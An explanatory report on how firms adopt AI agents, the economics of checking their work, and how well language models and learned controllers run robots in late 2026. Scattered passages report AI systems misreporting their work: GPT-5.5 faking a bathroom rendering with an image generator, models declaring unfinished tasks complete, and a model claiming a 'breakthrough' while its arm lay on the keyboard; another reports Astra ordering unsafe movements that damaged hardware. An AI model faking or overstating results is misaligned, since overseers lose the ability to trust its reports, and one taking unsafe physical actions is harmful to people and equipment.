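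That flat share means that hardly any additional firms, on balance, noticed a gain while AI spread to more functions. AI's effect on profit could still have grown, because the question was only whether there was any effect. A firm whose gain rose from 1% to 5% of profit would give the same answer in both years. Few firms were scaling agents in any single function. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

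The US Census Bureau asks a much larger and more representative set of firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". The share of firms using AI by that measure rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the American think tank Economic Innovation Group. When the Bureau began asking about AI "in any business function", the figure rose to 17.3%. Most of that jump comes from the new wording, so the two series can't be read as one continuous trend.

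The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share on the new question had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Most American firms are small, and those that use AI are larger on average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the firms using AI around the end of 2025 made up 18% of all firms but employed 32% of workers. Use also varies by industry. In May 2026 it was about 40% in the information sector and 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). These figures include any use of AI, so a firm where one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as one that uses agents to process its invoices.

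Firms have forecast their own adoption rather well. Around the turn of the year, 22% expected to be using AI within six months. The share using AI was 19.8% in early May and reached 22% about two months later than expected. Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match in 2025, when about 9% of firms planned to use AI by midyear and about as many did. These forecasts are easy because they cover only six months and firms can make them come true, but they are still more accurate than most of the forecasts that AI vendors and their advisers have made for the same firms.

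If the share of American firms that use AI keeps rising by 0.5 percentage points a month, it will reach 50% in spring 2031. If the odds that a firm uses AI grow at a constant rate instead, as they often do while a technology spreads, the share will reach 50% around the end of 2029.

### Why firms hand over less than agents can do

The odds that the best agent completes a freelance project rose sevenfold in about eight months, while the odds that an American firm uses AI at all rose by less than a third over a similar period. Some of the difference is delay, because a firm has to hear about a new model, test it and find money for it. But other obstacles would remain even if every firm bought the best agent on the day it came out.

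The most basic obstacle is unwritten background knowledge, which METR's tasks also leave out. A freelancer is a stranger to the company and needs a complete brief, whereas an employee may know that one customer always pays late but must never receive a reminder. A better model does not help until someone writes this knowledge down.

Firms also have to give agents access to their systems. Gartner warns that connecting agents to older systems often disrupts work and requires costly changes, and half of the marketing-technology leaders it surveyed said their organisations lacked the necessary technology and data. Access also creates risk. Claudius, for example, could sell tungsten cubes at a loss because it controlled the prices. A rule against selling below cost would have prevented this, but such rules also send some legitimate exceptions, such as clearance sales, back to a person. Firms seem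 to prefer keeping people involved to giving agents full control. In a Gartner (2025) survey of 360 managers of business software, 75% said their firms were testing or using agents, while only 15% were considering agents that work without human oversight.

Then somebody has to check the work. Suppose a person charges H for a project, the agent costs a, checking costs c, and the agent's work is acceptable with probability p. If a person redoes every failed project, the expected cost of trying the agent first is

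a + c + (1 − p) × H

Delegating a project to an agent saves money only if the agent's success rate p is greater than (a + c) / H, where a is the cost of running the agent, c is the cost of checking its work, and H is the price of having a human do the project. In the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent all of that on a project at the median price of $200, and checking cost another $40, it would have to succeed 95% of the time to save money. At the average price of about $633, it would have to succeed 30% of the time. Its actual success rate was 15.8%. The agent often spent less than its budget, and a firm can choose the kinds of work that agents do well, so delegation can already save money in some cases. However, cheap projects are hard to delegate profitably because checking takes up so much of the price.

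Automated checking would lower the threshold, but it isn't yet good enough for this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%, so at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted were not good enough. In one case GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, and an evaluator could only find this out by opening the 3D model.

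Mistakes that get past the check are the firm's responsibility, whoever made them. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, the check misses a fifth of its failures, and each missed failure costs $10,000 in refunds or legal fees, the average loss is $100 per project, half the price of the median freelance job. Raising the success rate to 99% cuts the loss to $20. Firms may therefore hold back work that an agent usually does correctly, then hand over much of it after a fairly small improvement in reliability. They have no reason to wait when a mistake costs little, such as in a first draft that an employee will rewrite anyway.

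## Why the same AI models progress more slowly in robots

The language models behind programming and office agents can also control robots, but they succeed less often when they do. *ROSWORLD* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same 40 computer tasks in two forms. In one, the model sent clicks and keystrokes through software. In the other, it saw the screen only through cameras and moved a simulated robot that had to press the keys and push the mouse. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completed 39 tasks through software, 28 with a pair of robot hands and 23 with a single rigid probe. Every model completed at least 31 tasks through software, but two completed none with the robot.

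The models usually planned the right steps and then failed to carry them out. OpenAI's two models pressed no key or button in about 30% of their attempts. In one failed attempt, the probe pushed a key down 1.4 mm, but the keyboard registers a press only at 2 mm. A weaker model reported a "breakthrough" in controlling its arm while its forearm was lying across the keyboard and pressing keys.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what is now called Moravec's paradox. Logic and mathematics are hard for people but take little computation, while seeing, walking and handling objects are easy for people but take a great deal. The usual explanation is that evolution refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things well without noticing the effort. Models also have advantages in software that they lack in the physical world, which is part of why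 a model that understands a task still can't do it with a robot.

### Four conditions that favour software

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a preprint by the group Grid Robotics, attributes much of the progress of software agents to four conditions, all of which are weaker for robots. For software agents, the model reads and writes the interface directly, a program can check the outcome, data are abundant, and developers can easily copy and reset the environment.

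A programming agent reads a file exactly as it is, and its edits change exactly the text it specifies. A robot sees only part of a kitchen through noisy cameras, which don't show how heavy a cup is, how slippery it is or how hard the gripper is squeezing it. The robot can also carry out a movement as commanded and still miss the cup. ROSWORLD comes close to isolating the effect of this imperfect sensing and movement. It kept the other conditions favourable: a program checked the results, the simulation could be restarted at any time, and the simulated world paused while the model computed its response. Astra still lost more than a quarter of its successes.

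Models do much better when a robot's own software handles the movement. Anthropic timed four tasks with a robot dog. A team without AI took 361 minutes, a team with Claude's help took 181, and Claude Opus 4.7 alone took less than ten minutes. Much of that work was probably programming a machine that could already walk.

The outcomes of robot tasks are also harder to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed in 2025 that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A programmer's tests show within seconds whether the code works. Somebody has to look to find out whether a robot has put a glass away safely, and AI systems that judge from camera images tend to report success when the evidence is ambiguous. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports results for two systems on ten tasks from RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms. The systems averaged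 83.2 and 42.0 points when the simulator revealed whether they had succeeded, but 63.5 and 26.1 when they had to decide for themselves that they were finished.

Developers can run thousands of copies of a programming task at once and reset each one in moments. Simulation gives robots some of the same advantage. Researchers who trained thousands of simulated robots in parallel needed about 20 minutes to teach a four-legged robot to walk on uneven ground. But simulators reproduce rigid bodies much better than cloth, liquids or the forces between a finger and a glass, and skills learned in a poor simulation often fail on a real robot. Practice in a real kitchen avoids this problem but takes far longer, because after each attempt someone has to put the dishes back where they started and replace any that broke.

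### The data gap in numbers

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other purposes. No comparable store of robot movements exists, so researchers have to produce the data by operating robots. For the DROID dataset, 50 people on three continents controlled robot arms over twelve months and made 76,000 recordings, totaling about 350 hours, or about seven hours per person. The collectors probably didn't work on it full-time, but the total still shows how slowly such data accumulate.

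Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the shortfall in robot data in 2025 as a "100,000-year data gap", which is roughly how long one person would take to read all the text used to train a large language model. A person reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 12.6 trillion words in that time. If an hour of robot operation is equivalent to an hour of reading, robots would need 2.5 million times as much data as DROID contains.

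The assumption that a year of reading equals a year of operating a robot is weak. A second of video holds far more raw data than the four words a person reads in that time, although most of it repeats the second before. A robot's model can also build on a language model, which already encodes what a dishwasher is for. Enough robots would also close the gap quickly, since 100,000 of them working around the clock would record 100,000 years of operation in one year. But few customers will buy robots before they are useful. Goldberg proposes making them useful with conventional engineering first, so that they collect data while they work.

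Videos of people doing housework are much easier to get, but they rarely come with labels for the exact position of each finger, and they contain no record of force. Variety matters as much as quantity, because a robot that folds a sock on one table may fail with a different table, lighting or sock. The designer of a test for humanoid robots told Béchard, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that each step towards generalisation seems to take about ten times as much data. If each of those three changes counts as one step, handling all of them takes about 1,000 times as much data.

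### Time, damage and wear

A robot's surroundings may change while it thinks for a minute, whereas a programming agent can usually think for an hour without its files changing. People start to tighten their grip about 74 milliseconds after an object begins to slip. In one test of direct robot control, Astra took 18.6 seconds per decision, about 250 times as long. In another, it made 250 decisions of about 40 seconds each to produce a 30-second walk, so the simulator had to be paused for almost three hours in total.

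Engineers can avoid some of this delay by having a smaller model control the fast movements. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a trained robot model proposed each movement and Astra either kept or corrected it. The robot model supplied 85.6% of the movement steps. This arrangement can stop a slipping glass from falling, but it helps less when only the slow model could identify the problem.

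*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Astra, on steering a simulated robot through city streets with pedestrians and traffic, both with the simulation paused while they thought and with it running. On the hardest routes, the models reached their destination in 91.3% of trips when the simulation paused and 94.1% when it kept running. But the share of trips completed without a collision, a hazard or a traffic violation fell from 19.8% (about 57 of 288 trips) to 0.7% (two trips). Collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per trip, and 84% of them happened while the model was thinking. When the models reasoned for longer, collisions rose to 62 per trip.

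The drop probably overstates the danger. The simulator counts a collision when a pedestrian walks into a robot that has stopped while its model computes the next move, but real pedestrians would usually walk around it. The models also received different instructions in the two conditions. The effect was milder in another simulated test. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that Astra solved 23 of 54 tasks with moving objects or people when the simulated world paused, and 17 when it didn't. Still, the models did worse in both tests when the world kept moving, and the tests show that a high completion rate can hide unsafe behaviour.

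Robots can also cause irreversible damage, including to themselves. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues let Astra control real robots in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), it repeatedly ordered unsafe movements, some of which damaged the hardware. Nobody was hurt, but the researchers stopped the tests. Safety training in text may not prevent such incidents. In a separate study, six leading models refused 72% of harmful requests in text but only 18% when they controlled a real robot.

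Robots also change as they work. Motors heat up, batteries lose voltage under load and gripper pads wear down, so the same command produces a slightly different movement in the evening than in the morning. One study used simulation to test eight vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. It changed only hardware and set-up factors, including camera position and motor strength. At the most severe setting, the models' combined success rate fell from 93.2% to 50.9%.

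### Brooks and Levine on dexterity

Roboticists disagree about whether more data would give robots dexterity, the ability to handle varied objects precisely with their fingers. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argues that videos of people at work can't teach it because they don't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people with numb fingertips struggle to light a match even though they can see it. Brooks adds that speech and image recognition succeeded only after engineers had spent decades learning how to capture sound and pictures, and that nobody has done comparable work for touch. He forecasts dexterous robot hands between 2030 and 2040, which leaves some time for that work.

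Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, expects much faster progress. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that his median date for robots that can run a household on their own was about 2030. He argued that general models already supply common sense about homes and objects, so robots need much less data than a language model that starts from nothing. Once a robot does one job well enough to be worth using, its daily work produces data for learning the next one. Many mistakes in housework, such as a badly folded shirt, are also much easier to correct than a car crash, so the robot can try again and learn from them.

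Brooks and Levine both have robot companies and therefore a commercial interest in the answer. Their arguments are easier to reconcile than their predicted dates. Brooks's objection applies most strongly to videos of people. A working robot can carry touch sensors and record the force in its own motors, so the data Levine wants to collect could include what the videos lack. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* provides some early support for this idea, reporting that a general model could interpret images from touch sensors in simulated tasks. But reliable touch data is still expensive to gather on a large scale, and robots that rely on vision alone have trouble with tasks such as inserting a plug.

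Levine's plan also depends on enough jobs that require little dexterity, because the robots have to start work before they become dexterous. Even if he is right that such jobs will soon pay for large fleets, his forecast of a robot that runs a whole household could be too early, because that robot must also do delicate work.

### GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller

In July 2026 there was little sign that general language models could control robots well. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several models controlled robots, including an arm, a humanoid and a four-legged machine. On 40 simulated arm tasks, the models made progress on individual steps but completed at most 5.5% of whole tasks.

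OpenAI released Astra in September, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on RoboDojo with 50 attempts at each of the 42 tasks. Astra received three camera views and chose where each gripper should move next, and ordinary software turned those targets into joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts without extra training for the tasks, while the best of 40 models built specifically for robots succeeded in 19.34%. With the same set-up as Astra, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88%. GPT-5.5 was also a recent model, though OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol between it and Astra.

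The table compares Astra with the best robot model on each task. Astra did better on tasks that require understanding and worse on many that require precision.

| RoboDojo task | Astra | Best robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 60% | 0.7% |
| Solve an equation with objects | 40% | 0% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Complete a set of game tiles | 0% | 90% |

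In the tile game, Astra could pick out the correct tile but never finished the task. It averaged 4% on the precision tasks. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that Astra succeeded in 76% of attempts on a benchmark that uses two arms but only 18.96% on another, apparently because the second uses robot hands with many more joints to control.

Models scored lower on a broader test, *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which combined 84 simulated tasks including household work, walking, driving and flying. Astra completed 16 of them, or 19.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 13. All five models tested failed the same 63 tasks. Astra failed all 11 tasks that involved legged movement or balance. Each model had only one attempt per task, so sampling error alone could put Astra's true rate between about 12% and 29%, and its lead over Claude is weak evidence that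 it is better. The way the models failed is more informative than their scores. They wrote programs to find objects in images and calculate movements, then dropped the object or declared an unfinished task complete.

Evidence from real robots is scarce. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, previewed a test on physical robot arms in its laboratory in October. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, leading programming agents took about 30 minutes, most of it thinking time, for a task that a person finishes in 20 seconds. At one-ninetieth of a person's speed, an arm working around the clock would do as much in a day as a person does in 16 minutes. That is fast enough for some tasks that can be left overnight, but too slow for a packing line.

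### Step limits, hints and tools

By November, researchers had published success rates for Astra on RoboDojo that ranged from 22% to 85%. The model was the same, but the conditions differed, as *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* sets out:

| What Astra had to work with | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A written description of each task, direct control of the grippers | 22.5% |
| The descriptions, experience from practice scenes, more reasoning | 37.8% |
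| Tools that an agent wrote, mostly for the benchmark's own tasks | 46.9% |
| A few general tools, no help with specific tasks | 69.9% |
| Demonstrations, up to ten times as many steps | 81.9% |
| General tools and about a page of guidance per task | 85.0% |

A step limit caps how much a robot may move before an attempt counts as a failure. Without a strict limit, a system can miss, try again and eventually succeed. In one case, a system succeeded 99 times, a rate of 47.1%, but 97 of those successes came after RoboDojo's normal limit. Applying that limit cut the rate to 1.0%. A slow success can still be useful to a customer who doesn't mind waiting, but it isn't comparable to one within the limit. Step limits also don't count computation time. RoboDojo allows between 8 and 76 seconds of movement, depending on the task, while in one study computation took 55 minutes on average.

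Hints can give the model information that a robot in a new kitchen would have to find out. Even in the 22.48% result, Astra received a description of each task and of how the benchmark scores it, which the 40 robot models did not, so its narrow lead over them is doubtful. More information doesn't always help, though. When Zhang and colleagues showed Astra an example of the same task with the objects in different places, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9%. It fell to 12.9% when they described the example in words.

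Tools explain a large part of the improvement. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), Astra wrote short Python programs that could perform several movements and check the results. It sorted objects correctly in 98% of attempts this way, compared with 56% when it chose every movement separately, and picked objects from a moving conveyor belt in 34%, compared with 4%. RobotWorld's main test didn't allow such programs to control the robot, so the 19.0% result may understate what Astra can do.

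The 69.9% result is the best evidence that general models are closing the gap, because Astra had no task-specific help. But that system's developers ran the test themselves, on layouts that were already public. Most of the other figures also come from preprints posted within two months of Astra's release, and no independent team has replicated them. Nearly all the tests took place in simulation, and many used a single run and paused the simulation while Astra computed its next action.

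These results are strong evidence that general models are getting considerably better at controlling robots. Success on RoboDojo rose about 25-fold from GPT-5.5 to Astra under the same conditions, and better tools then tripled it within weeks. But the results don't show that a robot can do the same work quickly, safely and almost every time. With an 85% success rate per task, a robot would complete ten tasks in a row only about 20% of the time if its failures were independent.

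### A formula for the lag

Moravec's paradox also has a formal version in economics. One model assumes that AI can do a task once the world's computing power reaches the amount the task requires. If computing power grows at a continuous rate g and physical tasks need k times as much as cognitive ones, physical work is automated ln(k)/g years later than cognitive work. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, assumes that k is 10 million and g is 0.2 per year. In that example, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92.1, a lag of about 81 years. The lag is this long mainly because of the assumed k. The estimates of computing needs that Bara quotes allow any k from 100 to 10 million, which gives a lag of 23 to 81 years. If computing power doubled every year, the same range would give 7 to 23 years. The formula also leaves out data, touch and the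 speed of decisions, so even a correct k would not give a reliable date for household robots.

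## What robots can do at work and at home in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra controlled mostly simulated robots. Real robots in warehouses, factories and homes are better evidence of what an employer or a household can expect, but companies report their results in very different ways. BMW counted the parts a robot moved, a laundry-robot company counted napkins, and many others publish only a video.

### Six measures of maturity

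A buyer would need at least six measures to judge a robot, and a video can leave out all of them.

| Measure | Question to ask | Why a video doesn't answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Task variety | How many kinds of object, place and job can the robot handle without retraining? | The film has one room and one set of objects |
| Speed | How long does the robot take compared with a person? | The film may run faster than real time |
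| Intervention rate | How often must a person help, per hour or per task? | Editors can cut those moments |
| Hours between failures | How long does the robot run before it stops or breaks? | The film lasts minutes |
| Cost per task | What do the robot, its installation and its supervision cost for each finished job? | Viewers see only the robot |
| Teleoperation | For what share of the time does a person steer it? | The operator can stand out of view |

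Videos of robot demonstrations are often sped up. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) describes demonstrations of bedroom tidying shown at up to ten times real speed. Hidden operators are a more serious problem. At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests while people partly controlled them remotely. Elon Musk did not mention this on stage, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*.

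Even an honest film is weak evidence of reliability. An engineer told IEEE Spectrum that a team had filmed a robot moving a bin to a conveyor. After two or three practice runs, the robot succeeded in all three filmed takes. A robot that succeeds only half the time would do the same one time in eight. This robot may well have been dependable in the laboratory, where the team had been running the task regularly.

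Outsiders easily underestimate the cost of deploying robots. Ani Kelkar, a partner at McKinsey, says the machine accounts for only about $20 of every $100 that companies spend on deployment (Jacobs, *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*). The rest goes to systems that protect people from heavy, fast equipment. Lighter robots might need less protection.

### Epoch AI's verdicts on 14 tasks

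In February 2026 Epoch AI published Rivière and Denain's assessment of robots that see, decide and act without human control. They chose 14 tasks that matter economically or require widely useful skills, and looked at the best robot of any shape for each. They reviewed the available evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer (the ability to cope with new objects and places), but did not test the robots themselves. They then put each task into one of five categories.

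| Category | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research (only fragments demonstrated) | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
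| Pilot deployment | Transporting a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied items; underwater navigation |

By late 2026, robots had made the most progress where the surroundings were controlled or small errors did no harm. A robot can be 10 cm off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new tasks and settings the main bottleneck, because most demonstrations use a robot trained for one task in one setting.

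The verdicts depend on how the tasks are defined. Robots had performed more of the cooking task than of the furniture assembly task, but cooking is also in the lowest category because it requires learning new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Some of the evidence is indirect. The reliability figure for warehouse picking comes from interviews with roboticists, and the one for underwater robots is inferred from years of commercial use.

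Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. They do not consider this the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day. But the longer day makes up for only part of the gap. In 20 hours, a robot working at a third of a person's speed does 6.7 hours of human work, and one working at a tenth does two. Slowness matters less at home, where the owner can go out while the robot folds the laundry.

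### Warehouses

Amazon deployed its one-millionth robot in 2025 and uses robots in more than 300 facilities, according to The Robot Report's *2026 State of the Robotics Industry Report* (2026). Most of these robots have limited autonomy. Mobile robots do well in warehouses because the operator controls the floor, the loads and often the routes. Amazon's Proteus, for example, moves loads of up to 400 kg at about 4 km/h on a single floor. Transport and logistics is the largest market for professional service robots, accounting for 117,000 of the almost 250,000 sold worldwide in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026).

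Picking is harder because the robot has to grip a book, a bottle and a bag of sweets in different ways. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks items from storage and puts others away at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't handle one. It can do this partly because Amazon built the workplace around it, in an area without people. Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy boxes from containers, seems to work faster than people, but an employee has to bring it to each container.

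Amazon's newer Blue Jay can pick, stow and consolidate 75% of the items in a warehouse. That figure measures the range of items it can handle, not how often it succeeds. Its share of the work may be smaller, because the remaining items are probably the awkward ones that take people longest.

Humanoid robots have also begun doing paid warehouse work, mostly moving containers. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) for the logistics company GXO. Alliancy's *Robots humanoïdes* reports that Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, about as many as 32 people work in a year. This total shows that customers use the robot for more than demonstrations, but it doesn't show how often people had to help it.

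### One failure in 4,000 picks

A robot that makes 500 picks an hour and succeeds in 99% of them fails five times an hour, or 40 times in an eight-hour shift. If every failure needs a person and the warehouse can accept only one intervention per shift, the robot can fail only once in 4,000 picks, which is a success rate of 99.975%.

The last column of the table is based on the assumption that a person takes two minutes to fix each failure. Its figures are upper limits, because two robots may fail at once and the person has to walk between them.

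| Success rate per pick | Failures per hour | Failures per shift | Robots one person can look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25 | 200 | 1 |
| 99% | 5 | 40 | 6 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 4 | 60 |
| 99.975% | 0.125 | 1 | 240 |

Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. At this speed, even a robot with a 99.9% success rate would fail four times per shift. The robot can still be worth buying, because not every failure needs a person. If a robot with a 99% success rate notices and corrects 39 of every 40 failures itself, it needs help only once per shift. How often people have to step in is therefore a better guide to labour costs than the success rate.

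Someone watching a ten-minute film of a robot picking items can't tell whether it would need help 40 times in a shift or once. The film contains about 83 picks, and a robot with a 99% success rate completes them all 43% of the time (0.99⁸³). If the team films three takes, it has an 82% chance of getting at least one without a failure.

Proving the higher rate takes much longer. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 4,000 picks, a tester needs about 12,000 picks without a failure, which takes 24 hours. A robot that takes three minutes to fold a towel would need 600 hours to fold 12,000. These tests also have to include the range of objects, lighting and wear that the robot will encounter in use.

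Raising the success rate from 99% to 99.975% means cutting failures 40-fold, or halving them 5.3 times. If failures halved every 20 months, the pace METR estimated for Tesla drivers' takeovers, the improvement would take almost nine years. If they halved every four months, as fast as time horizons in software have recently doubled, it would take less than two. Neither rate was measured on picking robots, so these figures only illustrate how long it can take to get from a good demonstration to deployment.

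Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, said in January 2026 that customers typically take two to three years to adjust their operations to robots. He expected the company's humanoid to begin factory tests that year and to be deployed in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CES2026* (2026). In November, GXO agreed to put up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids into warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, as Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports.

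### Factories

Factories had five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, and installed more than 600,000 new ones that year. The International Federation of Robotics counts any automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes as an industrial robot. The definition doesn't require a robot to see or decide anything, and most of these machines repeat a fixed routine, such as welding the same joint on thousands of car frames. They are fast and reliable, but each does very few different tasks, so their number is not evidence that AI can control robots.

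Their success also makes it unclear how much work is left for more flexible robots. Rivière and Denain describe the view that manufacturers have already divided their work between specialised machines and people who do the thinking, which leaves few jobs that need only more dexterity. But cheaper and more general robots could help small firms that can't afford a custom assembly line.

A trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, provides some of the best-documented figures for a humanoid robot. Over ten months in 2025, the Figure 02 picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 operating hours, or about 72 an hour, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. BMW published its own account of the pilot, which makes the figures more credible because BMW is a customer,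 not the robot's maker. But the robot did one narrow job behind extra safety barriers, and parts per hour doesn't measure how often people intervened.

The trial also exposed reliability problems in the electronics of the forearm and wrist, according to Sacra, and Figure tried to fix them in its next model. Sacra reports that 40 of the newer robots have since gone to the same plant.

A robot's cost per task depends heavily on how long it lasts. Rivière and Denain put the price of Figure's robot at $130,000. If a robot at that price lasted only 1,250 hours, the machine alone would cost $104 an hour, or $1.44 per part at BMW's rate. If it lasted 20,000 hours, it would cost $6.50 an hour, or 9 cents per part. Installation, repairs and supervision would add to these costs.

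The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids for a more delicate job, inserting connectors on flexible cables into battery packs. It claims 99% reliability at human speed. If this holds up, it is impressive, because flexible cables twist and sag. But at 99% reliability, a robot that inserts 100 connectors an hour still makes about one bad connection in that time, which a person or another machine has to find.

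### Homes

Robot vacuums are common although they can do very little. They work because a vacuum that misses a corner one day can clean it the next. Rivière and Denain put the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion. But wide use doesn't guarantee that a manufacturer makes money. iRobot, one of the best-known makers, filed for bankruptcy protection in December 2025.

NEO, a humanoid robot from 1X, is meant to do many household jobs. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, and 1X planned its first American deliveries for 2026. Early units can do only basic tasks on their own. For anything else, owners can schedule a session in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual-reality headset sees through NEO's cameras and controls it. 1X also uses these sessions to train the robot's AI.

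In an early press test, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it almost fell over while closing a dishwasher. A person was steering it the whole time, so the test did not measure NEO's AI. Some of the slowness must come from the robot's body, the controls or the connection to the operator, which suggests that better AI alone would not make NEO quick.

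The value of a subscription depends on how much work the robot does. If NEO saves its owner half an hour of housework a day, each hour saved costs about $33. If it saves two hours a day, each costs about $8. 1X also has to pay the person who steers the robot, so it could lose money on a robot that often needs an expert, even if the owner finds it useful. Teleoperation is also useful outside homes. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, but the company says a person had to take control in many unusual situations.

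Laundry robots have made more progress in businesses than in homes. Over three months, a robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, and 99% of them passed the quality check. A laundry can refold the 2,000 or so that failed and can limit the robot to towels and napkins, whereas a household's basket might contain jeans, socks and an inside-out jumper.

### Results from robots with learned control

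Most of the newer robots learn their movements from data instead of following a program. The table shows results on real robots, from the highest success rate to the lowest.

| System | Task | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DYNA-1 | Folding napkins | More than 850 in one 24-hour run | 99.4% |
| Figure's humanoid | Sorting packages | One uncut hour | About 95% |
| Physical Intelligence | Folding clothes | T-shirts and shorts / jeans | 95% / 75% |
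| ByteDance's GR-RL | Threading shoelaces | No new kinds of shoe | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | Lacing shoes | Easy / messy version | 70% / 40% |
| Figure's Helix 2.5 | Tidying toys, folding towels, making beds | 420 attempts in 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the companies, but success rates are highest for repetitive work with similar objects. DYNA-1 folded napkins for 24 hours without human intervention, and its result implies about five failures. It folded about 35 napkins an hour, supposedly 60% of human speed. That would mean a person takes about a minute per napkin, which seems slow for a professional.

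Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in 2025, plugged power, USB and network cables into a computer and unplugged them. The ports were on the front panel, where the robot could easily see and reach them. Rivière and Denain therefore did not count this as connecting cables inside a computer, where a robot has to work in a cramped case with a poor view.

Recordings from varied homes seem to help robots cope with new places, even when the recordings come from a different kind of robot. Physical Intelligence's full π0.5 model succeeded 83% of the time on tasks like those in its training, compared with 57% for a version trained without data from stationary robots in many other homes. In less familiar situations, the full model followed instructions 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the reduced version.

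Figure's test of Helix 2.5, published on 17 September 2026, is the most demanding in the table. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robot, although it had practised the three tasks elsewhere. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the scoring rules in advance and used one unchanged model per task. The robot had to finish the whole task, and a safety intervention counted as a failure. It succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, according to Леви's *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. A version without prior training on videos of people succeeded in 8 or 9% of attempts.

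A robot that completes a whole task in 56% of attempts can still be fairly reliable at each step. The tidying task involved 13 to 15 toys. If the robot cleared 14 toys in 56% of attempts, and each toy was an independent step, it succeeded with about 96% of individual toys. To clear the room in 99% of attempts, it would need to succeed with about 99.93%. The time limits were generous, at one minute per toy and three minutes per towel.

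In *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, Figure's own film of its previous model, two robots tidy a bedroom in under two minutes. That model depended on data from the places where it would work, so the film is not evidence that the robots could have done the same in an unfamiliar bedroom.

A robot's failure rate can depend as much on the tasks as on the robot. According to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), Stanford's AI Index found that robots fail about 88% of household tasks, compared with 44% in Figure's test. The two results come from different tasks and rules, and neither is a general failure rate for household robots.

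The success rates in the table come from the companies and laboratories that built the systems, and no outside group has confirmed them. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* makes the same point about Helix 2.5. Independent tests are rare partly because testing real robots is expensive. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes RoboArena, an attempt to share the work. Volunteers compare pairs of robot models on real hardware, and each model gets a chess-style Elo rating.

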